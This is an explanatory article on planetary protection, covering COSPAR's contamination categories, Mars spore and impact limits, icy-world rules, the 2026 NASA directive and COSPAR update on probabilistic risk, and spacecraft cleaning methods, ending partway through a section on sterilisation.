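# Planetary protection rules and the autonomy of robotic space explorers

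## What is forward contamination, and why are there rules against it?

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and protecting Earth from any life that may exist there. For many destinations, it requires little more than paperwork. For Mars and for icy moons with oceans of liquid water beneath their crusts, such as Jupiter's Europa and Saturn's Enceladus, it affects how engineers build a spacecraft, the path it flies and which ground it may touch after landing.

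The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a scientific organisation founded in 1958, sets the international standard for planetary protection. It published the current version, the COSPAR Policy, in January 2026 and describes it as voluntary and not legally binding (COSPAR, 2026). Space agencies such as NASA draw on the policy when they write requirements for their own missions.

Forward contamination means carrying living organisms or organic material from Earth to another world. It is a risk with anything that lands or crashes where life might become established, or where people might later look for life. Back contamination means bringing possible extraterrestrial life to Earth or to the Moon, which COSPAR counts as part of the same environment so that people can travel freely between the two. Only missions that bring something back can cause it.

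### How a microbe can spoil a search for life

Suppose a cook tests whether a pot of broth has gone off by taking a sample with an unwashed spoon. Two days later the sample is cloudy with bacteria. The cook can't tell from the cloudiness whether the bacteria came from the pot or the spoon.

Tests for life on other planets share this weakness because their designers know of only one kind of life. A study group that met in Florence in May 1964 made this point in a report collected in COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*. The group reasoned that scientists looking for alien life can only look for substances that behave like the living things they already know, so any instrument that can detect alien life will also detect organisms from Earth. Once contaminants have arrived, nobody can tell whether a positive result is genuine. COSPAR now calls a positive result caused by contamination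 a false positive, and warns that one could keep a returned sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict rules for every later mission.

Biologists could sometimes identify a stray Earth bacterium by its DNA, but DNA in organisms found on Mars could be hard to interpret. Lederberg and Cowie (1958), in *Moondust*, noted that biologists would have to ask whether DNA had arisen twice or whether drifting spores had carried a shared ancestor from one planet to the other. A contaminated spacecraft adds a third possible explanation, that the organisms came from Earth on the spacecraft.

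Contaminants may also multiply. The Florence group imagined a single organism that divides once every 30 days, which is very slow for a bacterium. After eight years, or about 97 doublings, there would be roughly 10²⁹ cells, a number the group thought comparable to all the bacteria on Earth. The group offered this only as a simple illustration. It assumes that no cell dies and that nothing already living there competes with the newcomers, and on any real planet food or water would run out long before then. Still, the calculation explains why the early planners worried about even one surviving organism.

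### Bioburden, spores and special regions

Nobody can be confident that a spacecraft is perfectly sterile at launch, so the rules use a measure called bioburden, which is the number of living organisms on or in the spacecraft, as measured by a defined test. For Mars missions, the test counts spores. The COSPAR Policy defines a spore more narrowly than a biology textbook does, as a microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows in a standard culture within three days. Engineers chose this unit early in Viking, NASA's Mars landing project of the 1970s, because microbes that withstand heat are among the hardest to kill.

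The count is therefore a stand-in for the full microbial population. Laboratory culture can miss as many as 99 per cent of the microbes in a sample, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. A spacecraft with a bioburden of a thousand spores also carries an unknown number of microbes that the test does not detect.

A special region is a place on Mars where Earth microbes might be able to multiply. The category dates from 2002, and its formal definition also includes any place with a high potential for living Martian organisms, though COSPAR currently recognises none on that ground. Technicians determine a spacecraft's bioburden in the cleanroom before launch, apart from some recontamination, but whether the spacecraft enters a special region depends on where it lands, where it then drives and how deep it drills.

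### From the first warnings to the treaty

The International Astronautical Federation tried to coordinate efforts to prevent interplanetary contamination in 1956, a year before the first satellite, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). In 1957 the US National Academy of Sciences took up the issue and asked the International Council of Scientific Unions for help.

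Concern about forward contamination began with the Moon. Astronomers supposed that it had gathered a layer of cosmic dust over the ages, and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to search that dust for spores and for the chemical beginnings of life. In his undated memorandum *Cosmic Microbiology*, he feared that the first rocket might be crashed there for show, "perhaps carrying casual dirt, pigment or even a dog". A footnote puts the Moon's surface at about 4×10¹³ square metres and the bacteria in contaminated material at around 10¹³ per kilogram. At that rate, four kilograms of dirt would carry one bacterium for every square metre of the Moon.

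Lederberg and Cowie worried most that people could ruin the evidence on the Moon well before they could study it. In 1958, rockets could already hit the Moon, but rockets that could bring back a sample were still years away. The same delay between reaching a place and being able to study it has occurred at each new destination.

In March 1958 the International Council set up a Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration. Its members worried about microbes and cruder threats, including a proposal to explode a nuclear device on the Moon, and they called for a code of conduct. The council disbanded the committee in 1959 and passed the subject to COSPAR, which formed a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments in the spring of 1962, according to the COSPAR representative's statement to delegates in the United Nations' *International co-operation in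 the peaceful uses of outer space* (1963).

In 1964 the Consultative Group proposed that the United Nations declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", and it asked the launching nations to plan only flybys of the planet for the time being. The resolution COSPAR adopted that year was more modest and more exact. It accepted a sterilisation standard for landers, under which the chance of a single living organism being aboard had to be less than one in ten thousand, and a limit on accidental crashes by unsterilised craft. It also called for "all practical steps" to keep Mars uncontaminated until scientists had finished looking for life there.

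Three years later the principle entered international law. The Outer Space Treaty, which the United Nations (2002) reprints in full, opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and came into force that October. Article IX requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds when exploring them, and to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. Article VI makes states responsible for everything their nationals do in space, including private companies, which states must authorise and continually supervise.

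The treaty sets no numerical limits and, as Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues (2023) note in *Planetary protection*, does not clearly define "harmful contamination". States have filled the gap with COSPAR's guidance, although the treaty does not require them to. The National Academies found in 2018 that they had done so for five decades without a serious dispute over what Article IX means. That is a good record for a voluntary standard, but in that period few countries, and no private companies, flew missions that raised contamination concerns.

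### Science, or the life that may be there

People who agree that a spacecraft should arrive clean may still disagree about whom the cleaning is for.

COSPAR's Policy is meant to protect scientists and the inhabitants of Earth. It states that research into chemical evolution and the origin of life "must not be compromised", and that Earth must be protected from whatever a returning spacecraft carries. The emphasis on research goes back to COSPAR's early standard. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, wrote that the studies behind that standard had treated detecting and describing life as the overriding value. In 2018 the National Academies committee deliberately kept the aim narrow. Its interim report had spoken of protecting other worlds "in their natural state", but the committee struck the phrase from the final version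 so that nobody would think it meant to go beyond protecting the search for life.

The time limit in the rules also suggests that their purpose is to keep the evidence clean while researchers examine it. COSPAR asks for protection during a period of biological exploration, which lasts 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds. A duty to any Martian life for its own sake would presumably not end after 50 years.

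In an interview for NASA's *Putting the Ethics into Planetary Protection* (2018), Brent Sherwood, who managed the formulation of science missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said that the contamination limit had always been about protecting future science. He objected that nobody had discussed protecting another world's biosphere for its own sake, "because it may not be ours to mess up".

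This criticism slightly overstates the history. When the Consultative Group listed its reasons in 1964, it put the risk of interfering with "possible extraterrestrial ecologies" first and the protection of future surveys second. But the Policy's stated aim doesn't include the first concern, so the criticism is right on that point.

Sherwood, Ponce and Waltemathe, in *A Historic Choice of Number*, do not claim to know that the one-in-ten-thousand limit is wrong. They trace it to what hospitals of the 1940s could achieve when they sterilised equipment, and they observe that it once covered a whole series of missions and now applies to each mission separately. It may still be appropriate, they allow. Their complaint is that nobody has asked a wide enough range of people, and they want that conversation before agencies commit money to missions that might enter an alien ocean. (They also call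 the limit enforceable under international treaty, which is hard to square with COSPAR's own description of its Policy as non-binding.)

The National Academies committee also considered the ethical question but did not judge the merits of the argument, saying that the debate had not advanced far enough to support recommendations and that the committee had no mandate to study it.

For most missions, the scientific and ethical reasons justify the same cleaning, but they could justify different standards if instruments could tell every Earth microbe from every alien one. The scientific case for strict cleaning would then be much weaker, because contaminants would no longer be mistaken for native life, although they could still destroy the life scientists wanted to study. Any duty to the native life would be as strong as before. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe a microbe anything.

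### Distance, and who decides

These rules developed when machines did what people told them. That kind of control is harder to maintain over interplanetary distances because radio signals, even at the speed of light, take a long time to arrive.

| Destination | One-way signal time |
|---|---|
| Mars | about 4 to 24 minutes |
| Jupiter | about 35 to 55 minutes |
| Saturn | about 65 to 90 minutes |
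| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | a little over 4 years |

Each planet has a range of delays because its distance from Earth changes as both orbit the Sun. The Mars figures are the ones mission planners usually quote; simple geometry gives slightly shorter delays, about 3 minutes at the closest approaches and 22 at the farthest. A message and its reply take twice as long. If a controller sees a Mars rover in trouble and responds immediately, the response can arrive up to three-quarters of an hour after the rover sent its signal, and the trouble may have worsened by then. At Proxima Centauri, a reply would arrive more than eight years after the question was sent.

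Delay forces a spacecraft to make only some decisions itself. A descent to the surface of Mars takes about seven minutes, so in most cases it is over before controllers hear that it has begun. A fault that drains a battery also needs a response before instructions can arrive. A parked rover can safely wait a day for instructions, but it loses a day of exploring, and a short mission in a harsh place may have little time to spare.

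Engineers respond with onboard autonomy, the ability of a spacecraft to choose actions from its own data without waiting for a command from Earth. Even a simple rule aboard a rover, such as stopping when it tilts too far, gives it a small amount of autonomy, because the rover acts on a reading that nobody on Earth has seen yet. If a program in a control room plots the route from yesterday's photographs, the rover exercises no autonomy, even if the program is a very capable AI model. Staff can inspect, reject or change the route before they transmit it, and the rover then carries out a fixed list of commands. Many real cases are mixtures, in which people choose the destination and onboard software finds the way.

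The planetary protection rules were designed around human decisions. The Florence group of 1964 wanted a last safeguard that would steer a flyby craft away or destroy it if it drifted towards a planet. It described this safeguard as "programmed or commanded", meaning that people would either fix the response before launch or send an order at the time. The present Policy works in much the same way. Mission teams write a protection plan and share it for review before launch, report on their procedures within six months after launch, and, within a year of the mission's end, report which areas they may have contaminated.

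An autonomous spacecraft can make a choice that falls between those documents. Its software may choose which slope to drive down or where to drill, using pictures that no person has looked at. If the ground turns out to be a special region, microbes from the spacecraft will have reached it before anyone on Earth finds out. The rules rely on people to make the risky choices, in advance or by command, but an autonomous spacecraft makes some of them itself.

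## What do the rules require of a robotic mission?

The requirements for a mission depend on where the spacecraft is going and whether it will touch anything there. COSPAR sorts missions into five categories on that basis. In the stricter categories, a team may have to bake hardware and justify a calculation that covers the next thousand years. COSPAR approved the current version of the rules in November 2025 and exempts missions that were already in flight or far along in development.

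| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Mercury or Jupiter's moon Io | Almost none |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research, such as Venus, the Moon or a comet | A short plan and brief reports |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, of icy worlds | Limits on accidental impact or contamination; cleanroom assembly |
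| IV | Landers and probes to Mars and, by default, to icy worlds | Limits on bioburden or on the chance of contamination, with active cleaning |
| V | Any mission that brings material back to Earth or the Moon | The rules for the outbound trip and, for "restricted" returns, strict containment |

The boundary between Category II and the stricter categories depends mainly on whether Earth life could grow at the destination. COSPAR calls the chance of contamination "remote" if a world has no place where Earth organisms could survive and multiply, or if they would be very unlikely to reach one. It calls the chance "significant" if such places exist and a plausible mechanism could carry organisms there. Nobody expects bacteria to grow on the Moon, so it falls in Category II. Missions that land near the lunar poles or in permanently shadowed craters must still list the organic materials they bring,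 so that later researchers do not mistake a spacecraft's chemicals for native ones.

Category V applies in addition to the category for the outbound trip. COSPAR restricts all samples from Mars. For small bodies and icy worlds it asks six questions, such as whether the evidence suggests that the body never had liquid water, or that radiation has sterilised it. One clear yes lifts the restriction. Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024), who drafted the proposals behind the new icy-world rules, wanted to restrict every sample from an icy world, but COSPAR chose the six questions.

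### Spore limits and impact limits for Mars

COSPAR divides Mars landers into three groups. One of them, Category IVa, covers landers that carry no instruments for finding living Martian organisms. Such a lander may bring no more than 500,000 spores to Mars, including any between bolted parts or inside paint, glue and foam. No more than 300,000 of them may be on exposed surfaces, and those surfaces may average no more than 300 spores per square metre.

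Which of the two surface limits matters depends on the size of the spacecraft. At 300 spores per square metre, a lander reaches the limit of 300,000 spores when its inner and outer surfaces total 1,000 square metres. A smaller lander that meets the average limit therefore also meets the total. A larger one needs a lower average, which at 1,500 square metres is no more than 200 spores per square metre. NASA's planetary protection staff told COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection that the existing limits were not sufficient for robotic missions larger than 1,500 square metres, for crewed missions, or for missions that would use local resources (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026, *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*).

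Category IVb covers missions that look for living organisms, and Category IVc covers missions that enter a special region, whether or not they look for life. Both must meet the IVa limits and a much lower limit of 30 surface spores. For a life-detection mission, the team may apply the lower limit to the whole landed spacecraft, or only to the parts that collect, move and analyse samples if it keeps new microbes off those parts. It may also set a different limit to suit a particular instrument.

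In Category IVc, the rule depends on how the spacecraft gets into the special region. If it lands there, the whole spacecraft must meet the 30-spore limit. If it lands elsewhere and then drives or drills its way in, the team may instead sterilise only the parts that will touch the region and protect them until they get there.

Technicians arrive at the figure of 30 spores by calculation, not by counting. They clean the spacecraft to the IVa standard of 300,000 spores, then apply a treatment known to kill all but one spore in ten thousand, which should leave 30.

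A team can therefore demonstrate before launch that a rover meets the IVa limits, but the limits it needed to meet depend on where it goes afterwards. If a rover prepared under IVa drives into a special region, the mission breaks the rules even if the number of microbes on the rover has not increased.

Under COSPAR's rules, the probability that any part of an orbiter hits Mars must be no more than 1 per cent in the first 20 years after launch and no more than 5 per cent between years 20 and 50, taking equipment failures and operator errors into account. The same limits apply to a spacecraft that flies past Mars on its way elsewhere. The launch rocket has a tighter limit of 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. Engineers usually meet it by aiming the rocket slightly to one side of Mars and letting the spacecraft correct its own course after separation.

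If a team can't promise that its orbiter will stay up for that long, it can instead clean the spacecraft as thoroughly as a IVa lander. NASA did this with MAVEN, an orbiter that studies the upper atmosphere of Mars. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA's tracking network lost contact with MAVEN on 6 December 2025 and that engineers were still trying to restore contact the following month. Engineers can't command an orbiter to raise its orbit without contact, but MAVEN's compliance never depended on such a command.

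### Fifty years for Mars, a thousand for the ice

These limits apply for a set time, called the period of biological exploration. Its length depends on how often COSPAR expects missions to arrive. Doran and Olson-Francis recall in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment* that planners in the early 1960s set the period for Mars at 20 years because they expected about 100 missions in that time. COSPAR later moved to a "rolling" period of 50 years, which restarts with each launch. A lander launched in 2030 must therefore not contaminate Mars before 2080.

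The hundred missions have not yet happened. Doran and Olson-Francis count more than 60 attempts to reach Mars, of which about 24 arrived in working order and only 10 made a successful soft landing. They ask whether the 50-year period needs revising. If the period was meant to protect Mars through a hundred missions, their figures suggest that most of those missions have yet to reach the planet.

For icy worlds, the period is 1,000 years, counted from the start of this century, so it will end around the year 3000 for every mission, whenever it launches. Missions to these places are rare, and it may take centuries to explore them as well as people have explored Mars.

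### The new rules for icy worlds

Before 2026, COSPAR gave Europa and Enceladus strict protection and handled most other icy moons through a provisional version of Category II, which mission planners found unclear. The new Policy defines an icy world as a nearly round body whose outermost layer is mostly water ice. It lists 27 known or suspected examples, from Ceres in the asteroid belt to Pluto and Sedna. Every mission to one of them now starts in Category III if it flies past or orbits, and in Category IV if it lands, and the team must justify any less strict treatment.

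COSPAR also stopped using liquid water as the test for contamination risk on Europa and Enceladus, because some very salty brines stay liquid below -40°C but have too little usable water for life. The test is now whether a place is warmer than -28°C, the lowest temperature at which COSPAR assumes any Earth organism could multiply. Experts set that figure by subtracting a ten-degree margin from -18°C, the coldest growth on record at the time. For Mars, COSPAR also sets a minimum for available water. It omits that test for icy worlds because, as Doran and Olson-Francis explain, ice at -28°C is well above the minimum.

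To move down to Category II, a mission team must show that the chance of any piece of the spacecraft reaching a place warmer than -28°C within the 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The argument has three parts:

- how likely the spacecraft is to hit the target, or any other body of interest in the same system;
- what would happen in the worst plausible crash, at the worst angle and speed;
- how long the ice would take to carry debris down to somewhere warm.

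A mission to an icy moon can meet the requirement by showing that its debris would move through the ice too slowly to be a concern. COSPAR cites a 2013 analysis for JUICE, a European spacecraft bound for Jupiter's moon Ganymede, which found that debris would need at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough ice. COSPAR also accepts this kind of argument for Dragonfly, NASA's planned rotorcraft for Saturn's moon Titan. A team can disregard the brief heat of its own landing or crash unless that heat opens a route to warmer layers below. COSPAR expects the argument to rarely succeed for missions to Europa and Enceladus, because both moons may have pockets of water near the surface and may vent water into space.

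For a team that stays in Category III or IV, the same limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the chance that a *living organism*, rather than hardware, reaches a warm place. Cleaning the spacecraft therefore helps, as does anything that kills microbes along the way, such as radiation around Jupiter. If a lander can drive or melt its way into a warm layer, the entire lander must meet the limit.

These calculations include some factors that engineers control and others that nobody does. Benardini, Lalime and Spry divide the work at the moment of impact or landing. The project team is responsible for everything up to that point, including the spacecraft's trajectory, the reliability of its hardware and the cleanliness of its parts. NASA's scientists then estimate how the ice moves and whether a microbe could survive in it. A mission that keeps clear of a moon can avoid the need for those estimates.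 By January 2026, for instance, NASA's planned operations for Juno, its Jupiter orbiter, no longer carried any possibility of an accidental impact on Europa.

### The chain of probabilities behind the limits

The limits for Mars and for icy worlds look quite different, one a count of spores and the other a probability, but they have a common ancestor. In the 1960s the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman treated contamination as a chain of events, each with its own chance of happening, and the Viking project used their approach. Benardini and colleagues give the Viking formula as:

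Pc = Σ N₀ × Ps × Pr × Pg

Here Pc is the probability of contaminating Mars. N₀ is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, Ps is the chance that any one of them survives sterilisation, Pr is the chance that it gets off the spacecraft, and Pg is the chance that it grows. The Σ means analysts can multiply these terms separately for different groups of microbes, such as those on surfaces and those inside glue, and then add the results.

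The last factor, Pg, covers several things that could go wrong for a microbe. It has to survive sunlight, cold and dryness, reach somewhere habitable, and then multiply. When analysts separate these steps, and start from the microbes left after cleaning, the chain becomes:

microbes aboard × chance of release × chance of survival × chance of reaching a habitable place × chance of growth

Suppose a rover carries 300,000 microbes. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

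| Case | Microbes aboard | Release | Survival | Habitable place | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover stays on ordinary ground | 300,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3 in 10 million |
| Rover drives into a special region | 300,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Much cleaner rover drives into a special region | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 in 10 million |

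On ordinary ground, the rover's contamination risk is far below a limit of 1 in 10,000, because a stray microbe would almost certainly never reach a habitable place. If the rover drives into a special region, it carries microbes there itself. The chance of reaching a habitable place becomes 1, and the total risk rises ten-thousandfold, to thirty times the limit. Cutting the microbes aboard from 300,000 to 30 returns the risk to its original level. The Category IVc rule requires the same ten-thousandfold reduction before a rover may enter a special region.

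Strictly speaking, the product is the average number of microbes that would start to grow, not a probability. If each of N microbes has a small chance p of completing the chain, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is almost the same as N × p when the result is small. The difference is negligible for 3 in 1,000 but would matter for a very dirty spacecraft.

Analysts must also estimate each factor on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of growth, for example, is the chance that a microbe will grow once it has escaped, survived and reached a habitable place. If analysts treat the steps as unrelated, their estimate can be badly wrong when one accident affects several of them. A crash might break open a sealed box and bury the pieces in ice, which would make both release and arrival at a habitable place more likely.

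The method's greatest weakness is that some factors are little better than guesses. If the true chance of survival in the first case were a thousand times higher than the invented figure, the result would be 3 in 10,000, and the rover would exceed the limit even if it stayed on ordinary ground. Spore counts came into use partly to avoid arguments over such guesses. According to the timeline in Benardini and colleagues' slides, NASA took a simplified scheme to COSPAR in 1984 that replaced the full calculation with mission categories and spore counts. COSPAR still describes the Mars limits as the product of an older attempt to limit a probability to 1 in 10,000.

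### The changes of autumn 2026

In 2026, NASA and COSPAR both began to bring the calculation back for Mars. Its modern form, called probabilistic risk assessment, multiplies and adds the chances of each step that could lead to an unwanted event. It is part of a broader approach in which regulators set the required result and let each team show how it will achieve it.

Benardini and colleagues used a rover's wiring to illustrate the present approach. The aim of avoiding "harmful contamination" becomes a limit of 500,000 spores, and engineers meet that limit by baking the wiring at 150°C for 25 hours. For a crewed mission, they left the corresponding limits to be determined. Astronauts carry large and changing populations of microbes and can't be sterilized with heat. Doran and Olson-Francis presented early ideas for a probabilistic policy, which they hoped would "provide opening for creative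 solutions to accommodate crewed missions". The COSPAR Panel had not agreed to any of these ideas at that stage.

At the end of August NASA began recruiting outside experts for a review team called M-FORCE. According to the notice published by Cowing (2026), *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*, the team was to use more than 60 years of data to reassess the chances that microbes would escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars. It was also to judge whether the cleaning practices inherited from Viking still work. The review covers orbiters and Category IVa landers, and NASA scheduled it for September to November.

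NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman issued a directive on 29 September without waiting for the result. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces it in full. Under the directive, NASA would "immediately initiate a return" to a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission. Its planetary protection officer would review the requirements for every body the agency explores and deliver recommendations by December 2026. Isaacman wants NASA to move from detailed bioburden rules to models of how microbes leave a spacecraft, travel and die, which would also include the spacecraft's reliability. Missions actively searching for life will keep their existing requirements.

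Isaacman writes in the directive that the objective is "to further reduce this threshold", which literally means a smaller permitted probability and a stricter rule. But he also wants NASA to explore faster and cites the age of the current rules as a reason to change them, so he may have meant that NASA would loosen its requirements for missions. The recommendations will have to clarify which he meant.

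He also states that NASA is operating "at the close of the original 50-year" period of biological exploration. Under COSPAR's Policy, the period starts again with each launch and has no general closing date. His statement would make sense if the period had begun only once, perhaps with Viking's landings in 1976.

On the day of the directive, COSPAR's Panel endorsed a similar change after a year of consultation. According to the COSPAR statement in Cowing (2026), *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, a Mars mission could use its own model to show that the probability of contamination stays at or below 1 in 10,000 during the 50 years. Spore counts would remain as an alternative, so a team could keep using them for an ordinary lander and use a model for an unusual one.

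The Panel's endorsement does not change the Policy until the COSPAR Bureau approves it. As of 5 December 2026, there seems to be no report of that approval, and the January 2026 version remains in force. NASA does not seem to have published its recommendations either. *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) reports that M-FORCE met in Cleveland in October with eight outside members, including microbiologists, planetary scientists and a law professor. The team was to give its findings to the Administrator within weeks, and NASA was to publish them once approved.

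### Was 1 in 10,000 only a limit of technology?

Isaacman writes in his directive that COSPAR's threshold of 1 in 10,000 was "simply based on the limits" of what engineers of the period could achieve when they sterilised hardware with dry heat. If so, nobody decided that this was the right amount of risk, and NASA has less reason to treat the number as settled.

The history by Sherwood, Ponce and Waltemathe partly supports this, since it also points to sterilisation practice, but in hospitals rather than in the space programme's ovens. Benardini and colleagues record in their timeline that COSPAR adopted the figure in 1964, but they give no reason.

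The word "simply" is harder to defend, because the studies behind the standard put the detection of life first, as Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan recorded. That priority reflects a judgement about Mars's scientific value, which could not have come from the capabilities of sterilization ovens. The planners of the 1960s also considered how many missions would fly and for how long. Technology probably helped determine which number was practical, while scientific priorities explain why planners wanted such a small one.

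More importantly, the 1964 limit and the one that NASA now calls a return to it apply to different risks. COSPAR's 1964 resolution limited the chance that a lander had even one living organism aboard. The directive limits the chance that a mission exposes another world to organisms that could survive and multiply there. The invented rover with 300,000 microbes is certain to have living organisms aboard, so it would fail the 1964 test, but on ordinary ground it easily passes the new one. Limits on heat sterilisation could explain the 1964 test, which concerns only what survives on the spacecraft, but not how much risk of contaminating Mars people ought to accept.

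Risks from separate missions also add up. A hundred missions, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of contaminating Mars, would together have about a 1 per cent chance of doing so. When there is no more specific number, COSPAR's general guideline is that the chance of contaminating a world during the whole period should be no more than 1 in 1,000. If that were a cap on all missions together, ten missions at the new limit of 1 in 10,000 would reach it. The probabilistic route would confirm the shift that Sherwood and his colleagues noted, from one limit for a whole series of missions to one for each mission.

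### Arguments for and against the change

Supporters of a probabilistic route argue that it directs effort to the greatest risks. A spore sealed deep inside a metal joint counts as much towards the IVa total as one sealed in plastic foam that could shatter on impact, although the second is far more likely to escape. A probabilistic model can account for that difference, and for a landing site where nothing could grow. It can also be applied to a spacecraft too large for the present counts. COSPAR's Panel describes the change as an additional route that keeps the old objective. The National Academies' planetary protection committee was receptive even before the directive. In *CoPP Meeting December 2025*, it wrote that it better understood the "paradigm shift" that Mars missions required, and offered to help develop scientific consensus and tools for calculating risk.

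The doubts mostly concern whether anyone can supply the numbers a risk model needs. The National Academies committee met again in June 2026 to identify gaps in what scientists know about microbial survival and growth on Mars. According to Astrobiology's *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)*, it was also to propose further research that a risk model might require. Three months later NASA adopted the probabilistic limit as its baseline. In *לקראת משימות מאוישות* ("Towards crewed missions"), the Israeli science journalist Avi Blizovsky (2026) argues that a model may fit protection to a mission better than a fixed count does, but that its value depends on its assumptions and on how people check them.

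It is hard to check whether missions meet the limit on contamination risk because contamination is supposed to be so rare. If every mission met the limit exactly, NASA could fly a hundred of them and would most likely see no contamination, but the same would be true if the risk were ten times higher. Scientists can test individual steps in the risk estimate, for instance by exposing bacteria to Martian conditions in a laboratory, but they can't test the overall estimate against experience. A spore count is a crude measure of danger, but another laboratory can repeat it.

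Blizovsky also questions how burdensome the present rules are. He cites an April 2026 estimate by the European Space Agency that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5 per cent of the cost of the Rosalind Franklin rover mission and less than 1 per cent of the cost of the Trace Gas Orbiter, which is already at Mars. The estimate includes staff, investment, design, operations and supplies. These shares are modest, but they come from one agency and two missions. They are also of little use in estimating the burden on a crewed ship, which may be unable to meet the present limits at any price.

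Isaacman's exception for missions that search for life addresses part of the scientific objection, since it keeps the instruments on those missions clean. It gives less protection to the ground they will examine, because a rover that isn't looking for life may visit a place decades before one that is, and anything it leaves behind could still be there. The period of biological exploration exists to protect later missions from this kind of contamination.

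COSPAR's Policy states that its goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars", but supporters can fairly reply that the goal stays the same while the method changes. With the invented figures, the new method could allow a rover on ordinary ground to carry 100 million microbes, 200 times the number of spores that the IVa rules allow. Each microbe would have a one in a trillion chance of completing the chain, so the rover would just meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the same rover then entered a special region, the average number of microbes that took hold would rise to one, and the chance of contaminating Mars would be about 63 per cent.

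A team that uses the probabilistic route may therefore avoid a great deal of cleaning by promising to keep its rover away from certain areas. That promise is only as reliable as the maps, navigation and software that keep the rover away. NASA could make such a promise on its own, because the Policy does not bind it and Isaacman has told his staff to consult COSPAR "without presuming commitments or timelines". But *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026) describes the Policy as globally supported, and that support would be harder to keep if the largest agency began launching missions based on calculations that other countries' scientists did not accept.

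## How is a Mars spacecraft cleaned, and how is that checked?

Technicians clean a Mars lander piece by piece as they build it, because they can't reach most of its surfaces once the parts are bolted or glued together. They wipe microbes off, kill many of the rest with heat or chemicals, and try to keep new ones away until launch. They also take thousands of samples along the way. The spore count an agency reports at launch is an estimate based on those samples and on assumptions about parts nobody could sample.

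### The cleanroom

European Space Agency (ESA) rules require teams to assemble such hardware in a cleanroom of ISO class 8 or better and keep it in those conditions until launch (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026, *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook*). A cubic metre of class 8 air can contain up to about 3.5 million particles half a micrometre wide or larger, and this limit falls tenfold with each lower class number. Dust matters because microbes travel on skin flakes, hairs and clothing fibres. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich attribute more than 70 per cent of cleanroom contamination to the people inside.

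Workers on a Mars lander pass through a series of progressively cleaner rooms and may stand in an air shower for 30 to 45 seconds. In the cleanest area they wear sterile overalls, hoods, masks and boots, and two pairs of gloves. Filters clean the air continuously. According to NASA's Office of Planetary Protection, the air in its cleanrooms for sensitive hardware can change up to 350 times an hour, compared with four to eight times in a house.

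A cleanroom slows the arrival of microbes but does not kill them all. Its dryness and cleaning chemicals can prompt some bacteria to form spores, so the remaining microbes may be the hardest to kill.

### Wiping, heat and peroxide

| Method | Effect on a spore | Possible damage or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping with isopropyl alcohol | Lifts it off the surface, usually alive | Paint and similar materials can trap the solvent |
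| Dry heat, 110–200°C | Kills it, even inside glue or between bolted parts | Solder may weaken, adhesives may fail and mixed-metal assemblies may distort |
| Hydrogen peroxide vapour | Kills it on surfaces the vapour can reach | Silver coatings, rubber seals, some adhesives, paints and dry lubricants may deteriorate |
| Filters and sealed covers | Block its path but leave it alive | Cover material can disturb radio-interference tests |

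Engineers clean a Mars spacecraft mainly with heat. They describe its effect with a D-value, the time needed to kill 90 per cent of the spores. In dry conditions at 125°C, ESA uses a D-value of 30 minutes for exposed surfaces, one hour for surfaces bolted together, where trapped moisture protects the spores, and five hours for spores inside paint or glue.

Steel, aluminium and titanium all tolerate 125°C easily, but they expand by different amounts, so a part made of all three can warp. Early ESA work suggests that the heat may also enlarge the grains inside solder, with no visible damage at first. Cracks can then spread when the temperature swings repeatedly between about -130°C and 90°C, as it does for Mars hardware.

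Hydrogen peroxide vapour is an alternative for parts that can't take the heat. Going by ESA's figures, each tenfold reduction in microbes takes about three minutes at a concentration of 1.1 milligrams per litre. *The Evolution of Planetary Protection Implementation on Mars Landed Missions* (Kazarians, Benardini and colleagues, 2017) reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) treated more than 100 spacecraft materials with the vapour four times each. Most changed little or not at all, though some properties changed by more than 15 per cent. Engineers blamed an earlier gas, ethylene oxide, for several mission failures, and JPL stopped using it in 1963.

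### From 300,000 spores to 30

The 10,000-fold reduction behind the 30-spore limit for Mars is four tenfold reductions in a row:

300,000 → 30,000 → 3,000 → 300 → 30

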